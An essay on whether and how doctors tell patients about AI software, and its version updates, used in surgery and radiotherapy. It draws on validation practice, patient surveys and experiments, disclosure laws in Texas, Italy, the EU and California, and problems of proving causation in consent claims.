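Ferrario and Hatherley use a fictional example to show how information can be lost between hospital and clinician. A system helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the maker retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice changes in borderline cases. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the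 change handles a patient who should be transferred but isn't, and the patient deteriorates. The maker can show that the system stayed within its authorised limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at installation, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the update.

They propose a short notice on the screen where doctors make decisions, such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors could open a summary of the changes, while auditors would have a fuller record. The maker would inform the hospital, the hospital would confirm receipt, and clinicians would get the part relevant to their work. This could work well in radiotherapy, where staff already look at a screen before approving each plan. But the process ends with the clinician, so the hospital would still need someone to decide what to tell patients.

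### Labels, release notes and local tests in 2026

When makers update the label of a product with a change control plan, the FDA recommends that the new label describe the data behind each change, the evidence supporting it and how users will learn of it, for example through a version history. Few products have such a plan. The guidance is also not binding, and makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

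The FDA's broader guidance is still unfinished. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example of a "model card", a short summary of a model and its performance. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still planned to issue a final version. In October, the agency included guidance on AI and surgical robots among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even a good label can give only the maker's test results, not the hospital's own.

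Release notes can be even less informative. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Microsoft described one update to its image service only as "general performance and AI quality improvements". Makers of medical devices have stricter obligations, but a radiotherapy department would learn little from a note like that. The department needs both versions' results for each organ on the same scans, and a list of the patients for whom the new version does worse.

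A hospital can fill some of the gaps with local validation, which means testing the system on its own patients and equipment. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments assess the effect of every change to the scanner, workflow, software or model, and test the system again where necessary before switching it back on. They should also record who approved the update and have a plan for going back to the old version. In a radiotherapy department, this could work as follows:

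1. Staff keep 50 earlier scans, including some of patients with unusual anatomy, with outlines that experts have agreed on.
2. Before using a new version on patients, they run it on all 50 scans and compare the results with the old version's, organ by organ.
3. They look at the largest differences and calculate how each would affect the dose.
4. They tell the whole team which errors have become more or less common, and record the version and the date it came into use.

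These tests also have limits. If the new version made no serious errors on 50 scans, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. That rate applies before staff check the outlines, and the rate of injury should be much lower.

It is unclear how many hospitals do anything like this for surgery or radiotherapy. The closest evidence is *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government survey of hospitals that use predictive AI in their electronic records. In 2024, 82% said they had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 71% had done so for all or most. After installation, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models, but only 58% did so for all or most. These figures are self-reported and do not show how thorough the checks were. Small, rural and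 independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally, so their doctors may be least able to tell patients about the risk.

### What a doctor could say

Nearly all hospitals would be unable to follow a rule that made doctors give a separate risk figure for every version. But a hospital can know when its software last changed, what its own tests found and how staff watch for problems, and its doctors can tell patients this. If the hospital has not tested the new version, the doctor should say so.

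Suppose the woman with cervical cancer is at a hospital that has run the tests described above and regularly checks a random sample of outlines. Her doctor could truthfully tell her:

> "At each session, software will outline your organs and help us make that day's plan. Our staff check both before we treat you. The software last changed four months ago. Before using the new version, we tested it on scans from 50 earlier patients. It did better than the old one overall but missed part of the bowel slightly more often, so we check the bowel carefully. We have treated about 100 patients with the new version and have not found a serious injury caused by a software error. I can't give you a risk figure for this version because we have treated too few patients, over too short a time. The figures I gave you for bowel and bladder damage come from larger studies, which used earlier versions. Every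 month, an expert checks a sample of the outlines. If we learn anything that could affect your decision, I will tell you. We can also treat you without daily replanning, and I can explain how that compares."

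## What patients want to know and what disclosure does to them

A doctor could give the woman with cervical cancer that explanation in about a minute. She might be glad to hear it and still choose the same treatment. The difference between wanting information and using it to decide matters in law, because a risk is material only if a reasonable patient would probably weigh it in deciding. Many surveys have measured what share of people want to hear about AI in their care, but fewer studies have tested whether hearing about it changes their choices.

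### What people say they want to hear

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about using AI in their care, while only 7% thought it unimportant. About 80% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained lab results, compared with 72% for taking notes and 56% for scheduling appointments. These gaps are far larger than the survey's margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

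Pew did not ask about surgery or radiation-planning software. The closest item was scan analysis, and people would probably be at least as keen to hear about AI that guides an instrument near an artery. But more than half also wanted to hear about AI that books appointments, which is unlikely to injure anyone. People evidently have reasons besides injury for wanting to know, perhaps including privacy, so the Pew figures can't show which risks are material.

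In the same survey, 46% of American adults were not sure whether a provider had used AI in their healthcare, 16% said that one had, and 37% said that none had. Of the 16%, only 22% (less than 4% of all adults) said they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it.

Doctors report far more use. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026 and announced that 81% use AI in their practices (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). In the full results, it defines the 81% more loosely as "any awareness or use" (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). That figure combines the 72% who used at least one of 17 kinds of tool with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

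Even the 72% is not directly comparable with the patients' 16%. A doctor counts as a user if she uses AI for anything on the list, even if it affects few of her patients. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which patients would rarely see. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Pew, however, asked whether any provider had ever used AI in a person's care, which could include hospital radiotherapy software that the person's own doctor never uses. The gap suggests that patients underestimate how much AI their providers use, but we can't tell from it how many of the 37% are wrong. Such underestimation may also help explain why few patients ask about AI.

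The Association also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear liability rules ranked first, and requirements to tell patients about AI ranked last, just behind requirements on patients' consent. Because the question was about adoption, the ranking does not show that physicians oppose telling patients.

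Mello and her colleagues support their framework for disclosure with older surveys, which Stanford Health Policy quotes. The finding that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI matches Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023). The finding that 63% want to be notified matches *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024), which reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,021 adults. Respondents were asked how true it was that being notified about AI in their care was important to them. About 63% answered "very true", and fewer than 5% did not find it important. People aged 60 or over felt most strongly.

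Americans may also be growing warier. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

### Whether the information changes decisions

Survey respondents can easily agree that doctors should tell them about AI, and their answers do not commit them to acting on what they are told. Experiments that vary the information people receive can get closer to the legal question.

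Park (2024), in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, ran an experiment with 1,000 South Korean adults in 2022. Participants imagined that a doctor had recommended either open surgery to check for pancreatic cancer or a needle biopsy to check for thyroid cancer. Each participant considered one scenario in which a radiologist had read the scan and four in which an AI tool had read it. They rated how important various pieces of information would be in deciding whether to go ahead, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

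In one comparison, involving the biopsy, participants gave 5.66 to knowing whether the doctor had used AI and 5.38 to knowing whether the doctor had consulted a radiologist. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a twentieth of the scale's range. Participants gave higher ratings to knowing about the AI's performance (5.87), the doctor's experience with it (5.89) and whether the doctor and the AI had agreed (5.92). Knowing whether a diagnosis without AI was possible got the lowest rating of the AI items, 5.55.

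Park also compared these ratings with those for information that doctors already give. When a radiologist had read the scan, participants rated the biopsy's short-term effects on their quality of life at 5.68, almost the same as the use of AI. Park takes this as support for disclosing AI. Participants found the information about AI just as important when the tool was in common use, and when it far outperformed the average radiologist. This runs against the expectation of some legal scholars that the need for disclosure will fade as AI becomes common and outperforms doctors.

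These scores are hard to turn into a legal test. Every item in the biopsy comparison averaged above 5, so participants considered nearly everything important. None of them had to choose a treatment. They also rated ordinary facts about the biopsy, such as its benefits, higher when AI had read the scan, which may mean AI made them more anxious in general.

Two American experiments had people choose between options. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine that AI would diagnose a rash. Each participant made six choices between two clinic visits whose details varied at random. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, had 340 patients compare 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an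 irregular heartbeat. The table shows how many percentage points each fact added to the probability that a participant would choose an option.

| Information | Bracic and colleagues (rash) | Zhu and colleagues (smartwatch) |
|---|---|---|
| How well the AI performs | +32.5 for better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | +14.9 for high compared with low accuracy |
| A clinician is present or checks the result | +18.4 | +17.9 |
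| What the AI adds to usual care | Not tested | +15.6 |
| A regulator has approved it | +11.1 | +13.3 |
| The local hospital has certified it | +7.8 | Not tested |
| External rather than internal validation | Not tested | +3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | Not tested | +0.7 (not statistically significant) |

An effect of 18.4 points means that participants chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician present and about 41% of those without. Every option in both experiments involved AI, so the results do not show how many people would refuse AI. But they are good evidence that people use information about accuracy when they get it in plain terms. This is awkward for hospitals, because few can tell patients in usable terms how accurate the current version of their AI is.

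General warnings of bias may not change whether people choose an AI. Bracic and colleagues told some participants that the AI had learned from data on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people. These participants were no less likely to choose the AI than those who were told nothing about the data. People may already assume the data are biased when they are told nothing, or they may not be able to tell what such a warning means for them.

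More information can make patients less willing to consent. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* concerns software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. After a brief explanation, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. When the explanation included details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, the number fell to 57 (55.3%). These patients gave up little by refusing, whereas a cancer patient who refuses adaptive radiotherapy may give up a better treatment. The 26-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how many would refuse AI in radiotherapy, but it does show that the content of an explanation can change a decision.

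The doctor's attitude to AI also affects what patients choose. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, collected 2,675 responses to scenarios about AI diagnosis. According to Bracic and colleagues' summary, people were substantially more likely to choose AI if it had proved accurate or if their primary care clinician nudged them towards it. Two doctors could therefore disclose the same facts and get different decisions from their patients.

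### Patients facing surgery and radiotherapy

There is less evidence about AI that helps carry out treatment. In Pew's 2023 survey, 59% of Americans said they would not want AI-powered robots used in their own surgery, but most people answering such a question don't have an operation planned or a surgeon to ask about it.

Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. After hearing about robots that can perform some actions without a surgeon's direct control, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation involving one. The figure was 43% if the robot controlled the instruments and 14% if it made decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Participants wanted a thorough consent process. One said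 patients should know if an operation is "not completely up to the surgeon's control".

The sample was small and came from one medical centre. The interviewers described robots still in development, so the interviews are better evidence about future robots than about today's navigation systems. Still, they suggest that surgeons should explain exactly what the machine controls, as Dr L should have done with Mr K.

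Some people prefer conventional surgery even though they think robotic surgery gives better outcomes. Wu, Varnado and colleagues cite a survey of 727 members of the public in which 72% thought that current robotic surgery gave better outcomes, but 55% preferred conventional surgery. In the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* found that perceived safety was the only factor independently associated with preferring a robot. In September 2026, Dina, Tent and colleagues published a plan in *From Assistance to Autonomy* to test how Romanian adults respond as AI takes on a larger role in facial reconstruction.

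The most relevant study for the woman with cervical cancer comes from Leipzig, Germany. In *Digital support and artificial intelligence in cancer patients undergoing radiation therapy*, Springer, Hambsch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 154 patients in the middle of radiotherapy. The hospital routinely uses AI to outline the areas to be treated, and uses it in adaptive radiotherapy for some patients, with specialists reviewing each step. Only 16% of patients felt adequately informed about AI in their treatment, yet 79% would agree to it. About 27% feared mistakes by AI, and none trusted AI alone.

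The Leipzig hospital requires written consent when AI plays a part in delivering the radiation. The survey also included patients who had AI only in planning, and its results do not separate the two groups, so the low figure of 16% does not show that this consent process failed. Most of the 79% who said yes presumably knew little about the software, so their answers do not show that patients would still agree after hearing about a particular weakness in it.

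### Understanding and overload

In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed consent documents from 114 trials involving AI. They found that 66 documents (58%) did not disclose the type of AI or its intended use. Only 30% of the trials' public registry entries had the same omission, so researchers often disclosed more to the registry than to participants.

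The documents also covered risk poorly. Twenty-one (18.4%) mentioned no risks, and only three mentioned operational or technical risks, the category closest to a software error during treatment. Some of these trials may have posed little danger, since the team rated just over half as low-risk.

By the team's standards, only 16 documents (14%) were both short (under 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading) and readable. Readable meant a score below 13 on an index that estimates the years of education a reader needs. A text that averages three words of three or more syllables per sentence scores about 13. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read.

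These results are probably relevant to ordinary hospital forms, which usually get less scrutiny than trial documents. But Su, Xiao and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the documents, and trial researchers may have explained more in person. The paper's proposed minimum standards include a promise to update participants when an AI system changes.

Zhu and colleagues' short labels did better. Participants found a label easy to read in 87% of ratings, but too mentally demanding to read in 27%. Adding or changing facts did not significantly affect either answer. However, 78% of the participants who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants with lower health literacy also made less use of what they read. High accuracy raised their probability of choosing the app by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for those with higher literacy. A hospital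 that gives every patient the same leaflet may therefore mostly help those who already read medical information well.

Some patients don't want more detail. In *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, people who had just had the procedure disagreed about what they should have been told. Some wanted written information beforehand so that they could opt out. Many thought patients should not get a choice, and one said the information "just creates more questions". Participants thought any explanation should be short and in proportion to the consequences. By that standard, patients could be given a longer explanation when AI affects a radiation dose than when it helps a doctor examine the bowel.

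Information can also reassure people too much. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI. Zhu and colleagues found that telling people a clinician had verified the result made them more willing to use the app and less likely to want a second opinion. A doctor who says "our staff check every plan" should add that staff sometimes miss errors, because the patient may otherwise take the check as a guarantee.

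### Versions, updates and the patient's own hospital

None of these surveys and experiments asked patients about software versions, updates during treatment or how well a system performs at their own hospital. The most relevant results are mixed. Park's participants cared about a doctor's experience with the AI, and a major update makes some of that experience out of date. But in Bracic and colleagues' experiment, certification by the local hospital influenced people less than approval by the FDA or the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical centre, even though it was the only kind tested that could show how a system works at that hospital. Perhaps few people realise that the same product can perform differently in two hospitals.

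There is equally little evidence on repeated consent. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, 24 of 54 respondents wanted doctors to ask every time they used note-taking AI, and only six preferred to agree once for all future visits. But answering a question about note-taking is much easier than reconsidering cancer treatment after 12 sessions. One person interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought patients should have a choice while doctors were still testing a system, but not once it had been shown to work. Someone with that view might want to hear about a major revision but not a minor one.

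An experiment could test this directly. Researchers could recruit people who have had pelvic radiotherapy, since they know what it involves, and ask them to imagine choosing a hospital for it. Each person would get one of three explanations at random:

- Software helps to plan each session, and staff check the plan.
- The same, with a general warning that the maker updates the software and that its performance varies between versions and hospitals.
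- The same warning, with details: the hospital installed its version last week, and in tests on 50 scans it missed part of the bowel more often than the old one.

Participants would then choose between this hospital, another that has used its version for a year, and conventional radiotherapy. If the second and third groups made similar choices, the general warning would be enough for this decision. If many more people in the third group avoided the first hospital, the details would probably be material. If 10% of the second group avoided it, researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% in the third.

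Researchers could also measure how much a version's newness matters to people compared with a familiar risk. Participants would choose between pairs of treatments that differed in the version's age and the chance of lasting bowel damage. If they were equally likely to choose a week-old version with a 5% risk and a year-old version with a 5.5% risk, they would be treating newness as equivalent to an extra half a percentage point of risk. Another question could describe an update after session 12 of 30 and ask whether participants would want a notice, a new consent discussion or the old version for the remaining sessions.

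People may choose differently when the treatment is real. But researchers cannot ethically give real patients false performance figures, as Zhu and colleagues point out about their own labels. When a hospital next updates its AI system, it could instead tell every affected patient the truth and randomly vary only the format, for example a one-page notice or a ten-minute conversation. A few days later, researchers could check what patients remembered, how worried they were and whether any had changed their treatment.

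## What statutes and courts require doctors to disclose

Laws in Texas and Italy now entitle patients to be told that AI plays a part in their care, which is roughly the rule Rodriguez proposes. Neither law requires doctors to disclose the software's risks, its version or its record at the patient's own hospital. Patients who want that information still have to rely on general consent law.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis et al., 2026) distinguishes three issues that "consent for medical AI" can refer to: whether consent to the treatment is valid, whether AI's role is material to the patient's decision, and whether the patient's data is used lawfully. The new disclosure laws are closest to the second issue, but they don't require materiality, so a Texas doctor may have to mention AI even if no reasonable patient would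 decide differently because of it.

### Two laws in Texas

Texas's HB 149 took effect on 1 January 2026. As codified in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), it requires a provider who uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment" to notify the patient, or the patient's representative, no later than the day the treatment is first provided. In an emergency, the notice can wait until the provider can reasonably give it. The notice must be easy to see and written in plain language, though a link to a web page is enough.

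The *Business and Commerce Code* defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that outlines a rectum on a scan easily qualifies, but a robot that mills bone in a programmed sequence may not. A patient could therefore be entitled to notice about the software but not about the robot.

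HB 149 is less clear about which uses of AI require notice. It takes the notice's content from a rule for government agencies whose AI systems deal directly with the public, so the patient must be told that she "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A patient lying on a treatment table does not interact with the outlining software in any ordinary sense. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying to care in which the patient interacts with AI. On that reading, the duty would not cover most surgical navigation and adaptive radiotherapy.

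Two law firms read the Texas health care rule more broadly. Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" but expects Texas authorities to apply it to organisations that use AI in relation to treatment. Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026) advises providers to give notice when they use AI in treatment. The broader reading fits the text better, because the health care rule has its own trigger, "in relation to", which would add little if only direct interaction counted. A cautious hospital will probably follow the broader reading, since it is easy to tell patients "we use AI to help plan each session".

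The timing of the notice matters more when the system changes. The man with bladder cancer would get his notice by his first session. When the hospital installs a new version after session 12, HB 149 does not require a second notice, because his treatment was "first provided" weeks earlier. A surgical patient could get the notice on the morning of the operation, too late to look for a surgeon who works without the system.

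The state's attorney general enforces HB 149 but must give the provider 60 days to correct a violation before suing. If the provider is found to have broken the law and the attorney general recommends it, the provider's licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the licence or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. Patients can complain through a website but cannot sue. After a complaint, the attorney general may demand that the provider describe the system's known limitations, the measures it uses to evaluate the system's performance, and how it monitors the system. Much the same information would help a patient choose between two hospitals, but HB 149 does not entitle her to any of it.

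The other Texas law, *S.B. No. 1188*, took effect in September 2025 and has a narrower scope. Practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes" must tell their patients that they do. This includes using AI for recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The law doesn't specify a deadline or wording for the disclosure.

SB 1188 would cover software that advised 20 sessions of radiotherapy instead of 30, but probably not a navigation display or software that outlines organs after the patient has agreed to treatment. Covering dose plans, on the argument that they are recommendations based on the scans in the patient's record, would stretch the phrase "diagnostic purposes" a long way. The law therefore covers decision support, where Cohen, like Hatherley and Sparrow, sees the weakest case for disclosure, and mostly leaves out treatment delivery,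 where they see a stronger one.

### Italy's one-sentence right

Article 7 of the Italian Parliament's general AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), deals with health care. Its third paragraph, which has applied since October 2025, gives the person concerned the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. The right is not limited to diagnosis or to systems the patient deals with directly, so it covers AI-guided surgery and adaptive radiotherapy more clearly than either Texas law does.

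Article 7 does not specify who must inform the patient or when, and it sets no penalty for failing to do so. The duty most likely falls on doctors, because the same article leaves every clinical decision to them. Italy's federation of medical and dental associations (FNOMCeO) notified its local presidents of the law the day after its publication. But FNOMCeO's *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025) repeats the sentence on informing patients without explaining how or when doctors should apply it.

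Article 13 of the same law, which covers the intellectual professions, requires professionals to tell clients, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, about the AI systems they use. Italian law counts medicine among these professions. If Article 13 applies alongside Article 7, a surgeon might have to describe the system as well as mention it. But Article 13 was written for professionals in general and does not refer to error rates or versions.

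A hospital could also argue that the right in Article 7 adds very little. Article 3 provides that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which does not generally require doctors to tell patients about AI in medical devices. But a right to be informed is meaningless unless someone has a duty to inform, and parliament presumably meant the right to have some effect. A court could reconcile the two articles by treating the right as part of the doctor's existing duty to obtain consent, which does not come from AI law.

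Italy's 2017 law on informed consent may help patients more than its newer AI law when software changes. The 2017 law entitles patients to complete, up-to-date and comprehensible information about the risks of their treatment and the alternatives. A man halfway through radiotherapy could argue that his information was out of date once his hospital learned that a new version of the software made an injury clearly more likely. The AI law requires hospitals' AI systems to be periodically checked and updated but does not mention telling patients about the updates.

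### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

Two articles of the AI Act may entitle some patients to information about AI used in their care. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

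Articles 26(11) and 86 apply only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. In health care, the list includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public health services, but not guiding a surgical instrument or shaping a radiation dose. Medical devices normally count as high-risk instead because EU device law requires an outside body to assess them before sale. The two articles do not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason, so they exclude nearly all AI used in treatment delivery. A device that sorts emergency patients could be high-risk for both reasons.

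Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required makers of AI that interacts directly with people to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article would cover a chatbot that tells the woman with cervical cancer how much water to drink before a session, but not the software that outlines her bladder, because only staff interact with that software.

The EU AI Act will do more to inform hospitals than patients. According to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, its requirements for AI-enabled medical devices apply from August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Makers will then have to give hospitals instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and any changes planned in advance. A paper from the University of Pavia (2026) finds that when professionals use a system, the Act's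 transparency rules mainly concern what those professionals are told. A radiotherapy department could therefore receive a good account of a new version, but the Act would not require it to pass any of this on to patients.

This approach is consistent with Spector-Bagdady and London's view of who should be responsible for the safety of AI, but it does little to help a patient who could choose treatment without the AI.

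### Messages and recordings in California and Louisiana

When generative AI writes or speaks a message to a patient about their health, California's AB 3030 requires the clinic to add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

California's law covers messages to patients, not outlines on scans, so it does not apply to surgical guidance or radiotherapy planning. It also waives disclosure when a human has reviewed the message, whereas HB 149 has no such exemption for AI used in treatment. If California's exemption were extended to treatment, almost no current system would require disclosure, because staff approve nearly every plan. Yet human review can miss errors, as it did when the surgeons accepted most of the wrong suggestions about where to cut.

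Since 1 August 2026, Louisiana's Act 649 has required health professionals to tell patients aloud before recording any part of an appointment or treatment for AI to transcribe, according to Phelps Dunbar. The law concerns the recording, so a surgeon who dictated notes to AI during an operation might have to tell the patient about that software but not about the AI guiding the instruments.

The table compares the Texas, Italian, EU and Californian rules. None of them expressly requires anyone to tell a patient the system's risks, its version or how well it performs locally.

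| Law | Who must inform whom, and when | Uses covered | Penalty | Does it reach surgery and radiotherapy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Provider informs patient by the day treatment is first provided | AI used in relation to care | $10,000–12,000 for a violation that can be corrected, $80,000–200,000 for one that cannot, and up to $40,000 a day if it continues; possible further penalties from the licensing agency, including loss of licence | Yes, on the broader reading |
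| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner informs patient; no deadline | AI used for diagnosis, including some treatment recommendations | Up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, or $250,000 for misusing health data for profit; possible loss of licence after three violations | Recommendations for treatment, but probably not its delivery |
| Italy, Article 7 | Patient has a right to be informed; no person or deadline named | Any AI in health care | None in the article | Yes |
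| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Maker ensures that people know, by the first interaction | AI that interacts directly with people | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Only tools that patients deal with directly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | Organisation using the AI informs the person, or explains on request | Uses listed in Annex III | The same maximum for breaches of Article 26 | No, apart from a few uses such as emergency triage |
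| California AB 3030 | Clinic adds a disclaimer to the message | Unreviewed messages by generative AI about a patient's health | Action by licensing authorities or medical boards | No |

### Courts and the smart-knee suits

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a doctor breached the duty of informed consent by failing to disclose that AI helped deliver a treatment. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told Medical Economics in October 2025 that case law was limited and that there were still no clear standards for disclosing AI.

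Koliou and colleagues cite legal analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany which suggest that judges can apply existing consent law to AI, using concepts such as material risk, reasonable alternatives and experimental use. Doctors may have to disclose more while a technology is experimental or in transition. A hospital's first weeks with a heavily revised AI system might count as a transition, though a minor update would not.

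Patients in two lawsuits say they learned only after surgery that they had received "smart" knee implants. The suits could show how courts treat undisclosed technology. *‘Smart’ Implants Are Driving Up Health Costs* (Tahir and Norman, 2026) describes the case of Steve Russak, a 70-year-old Californian who woke from a knee replacement in 2025 to a text message from the implant's manufacturer. After four more texts, a company representative called and offered to help him set up some accessories, but Russak did not know what the caller was talking about.

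His implant, Zimmer Biomet's Persona IQ, contains a lithium-ion battery, sensors and a transmitter. If he authorised transmission, the device would send data about his movement to his clinicians and to Zimmer. The data include his step count, walking speed and stride length, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Says Doctor Implanted Data-Collecting Smart Knee Without His Consent* (2026). He has not set up the transmission, partly for privacy reasons, but he says the device has already caused him trouble because he recently could not have an MRI scan.

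Russak is suing his doctor, Zimmer and Canary Medical, which helped to develop the device. He calls the operation an "unauthorized implantation" and says that, according to Zimmer's patient materials, he should have had the chance to refuse the data collection or the knee itself. MATR's *He got a 'smart knee' replacement* (2026) quotes a further allegation, that the doctor admitted not telling earlier patients about the implant's "electronic nature, wireless transmission functions, or data-collection capabilities". Neither the doctor nor the doctor's lawyer answered Tahir and Norman's requests for comment.

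In the reported claims, Russak objects to hardware in his body and to the data it could send, which involves the first and third issues that Koliou and colleagues distinguish. The claims do not concern AI, and he does not allege that software guided the operation badly. A statute that covers only AI might not help a patient in his position, although most people would probably want to know that a new knee contained a transmitter.

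His case still bears on the bundling argument that consent to a treatment covers the tools used to carry it out. If he wins on consent, other patients can argue that agreeing to an operation does not mean agreeing to every feature of the device. The alleged wording of Zimmer's materials may also matter beyond this case. If a maker's update notice advised hospitals to tell patients about a new weakness, a patient who was not told could use the notice as evidence in the same way.

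But Russak's claim would be much easier to prove than one about a software version. The battery and transmitter are still in his knee, so their existence is easy to confirm. He can point to an ordinary implant as the alternative, and if the electronics prevented his MRI scan, the link to the undisclosed feature is direct. A patient harmed during radiotherapy may have none of these advantages.

### Proving that a version caused the harm

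Suppose the hospital installs a new version of its outlining software a week before the woman with cervical cancer starts treatment, and nobody tells her. She later develops lasting bowel damage. To win a consent claim in an American court, she has to link that damage to an undisclosed risk and show that a warning would have led her, or a prudent person, to refuse.

The patient first has to identify the risk. Her consent form listed bowel damage, so she has to argue that the new version made it more likely or more serious than she had been told. If nobody knew that or could reasonably have found out, the doctor could have told her only that the version was new, and she would still have to connect its newness to her injury.

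Statistics may not be enough to do this. Suppose 2% of patients suffer lasting bowel damage with the old version and 3% with the new one. If the new version adds injuries without preventing any, then of every three patients injured with it, two would have been injured anyway. The chance that it caused her injury is

(3% − 2%) / 3% = 1/3

Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. On this reasoning, the new version's risk would have to be more than double the old version's 2%, or above 4%. Yet a hospital with 150 patients on each version could not reliably detect an increase unless the new rate were above 9%. The new version could therefore cause most of the injuries among the hospital's patients without the hospital detecting the increase from its own figures.

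The calculation also holds only if the new version prevents no injuries, which is often doubtful. An update can move errors from some patients to others. Suppose that, among 100 patients, the old version would injure Anna and Beth. The new version spares Anna, still injures Beth, and injures Carol and Dora. The rates are again 2% and 3%, but now two of the three injured patients would have been unharmed with the old version. The overall rates cannot show which situation the woman is in.

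In an extreme case, the old and new versions might injure equal numbers of patients but entirely different ones. Every patient injured with the new version would then have avoided injury with the old one. But if nobody could tell beforehand which patients would do better with which version, the change was not material when they consented. A patient could therefore prove that the new version caused her injury and still lose her consent claim.

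Better evidence would come from her own treatment. An expert could run her 25 daily scans through both versions and compare the results. If the new version missed a loop of bowel that the old one would have found, staff didn't correct the error, and the extra dose fell where she was injured, her case would be far stronger than it is on the statistics alone. The expert would need the version number, the scans, the software's first outlines, the changes staff made, the plans they delivered, and a working copy of the old version, which the maker may no longer support. Planning software's output can also vary at random, so a second run might not reproduce her plan exactly.

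Santangelo and colleagues warn that without compatible audit trails, it may be practically impossible to reconstruct what caused an injury in robotic surgery. Investigators would need technical logs, maintenance and training records, any video the hospital had lawfully kept, and a clear account of what people did. From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That could help after a surgical accident whose effects are obvious at once. But if bowel damage appears two years after radiotherapy, the logs may be gone unless the hospital keeps them as long as the rest of the patient's record.

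Even perfect records would not show what the patient would have decided. Few prudent people with cervical cancer would refuse radiotherapy because the software was a week old. She might have chosen conventional radiotherapy, but if that carried a 4% risk of the same damage, it would have made her injury more likely. Her best argument may be that she would have gone to a hospital still using the old version or, if a short delay was safe, waited until staff had tested the new one.

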